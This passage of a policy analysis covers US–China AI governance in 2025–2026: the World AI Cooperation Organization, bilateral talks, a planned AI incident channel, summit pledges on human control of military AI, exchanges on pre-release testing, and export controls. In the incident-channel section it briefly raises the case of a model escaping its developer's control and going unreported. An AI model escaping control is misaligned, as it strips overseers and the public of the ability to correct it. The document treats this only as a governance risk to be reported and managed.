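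Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. On 6 November 2026 the NPC Standing Committee ratified the agreement to establish it, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Its effect on convergence will depend more on who joins than on its charter. According to Geopolitechs, China wants the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance, while the United States is reluctant to endorse this. If the United States and the European Union stay out, the organisation could spread Chinese norms among its members without bringing them any closer to Western ones.

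### The China–US dialogue

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. That November, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Formal talks on AI risk then stopped until 2026.

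Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent wanted it to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety. After their September summit in Washington, the two sides announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but Xinhua's announcement calls the subject "artificial intelligence".

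The channel is the most concrete result, but its rules are still missing. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using it. By mid-November, nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The domestic rules make this worse. If a Chinese developer has no duty to report that a model has escaped, Beijing may learn of it too late to warn anyone, and the same could happen with a developer in California.

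Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state broadcaster's account, proposes that China and the United States first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They should then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do about a side that fails to report. The commentary also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggests that California could build trust with China before the federal government does.

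The Shenzhen summit on 19 November added general promises. Trump said afterwards that the leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, BigGo Finance reports. Bessent announced that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), which would greatly extend the 2024 nuclear understanding. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only a general call by Xi to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the military pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Neither the pledge nor the guardrails would change what a commercial developer has to test.

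Pre-release testing is one item on the US-China agenda that could bring the two countries' safety norms closer. Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as ChinaTechNews.com reports in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In an op-ed for Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Testing is the easier place to start, since the two countries already share some methods and neither would have to pass a law. But exchanging tests also carries a risk, because a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid contains useful information about how to attack one. No results from a separate November session of the dialogue are publicly known.

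### What pulls the norms apart

Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. According to a Fudan University review, a House committee has also advanced the MATCH Act, which would align allied countries' controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. Limits on Chinese models have also grown, starting in 2025 when some American states and federal agencies banned DeepSeek from official devices. In November Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous", said attackers were using them, and described the American lead as the best defence.

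Each of these measures has a security rationale, but each also makes the next American safety proposal look like another way to hold China back. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a Chinese state media article that accuses Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Cai says China will not accept frameworks that the United States defines alone. Chinese officials are therefore more likely to adopt a European term, an international standard or a jointly written test than an American rule with the same content.

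The distrust is mutual. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith and wants a narrow dialogue backed by maximum pressure on export controls. Others have discussed trading "chips for safety", in which Washington would relax those controls in return for stronger Chinese commitments. Such a deal would be hard to enforce. China could keep the chips after breaking its promises, and Washington would struggle to detect the breach because most Chinese safety assessments are secret.
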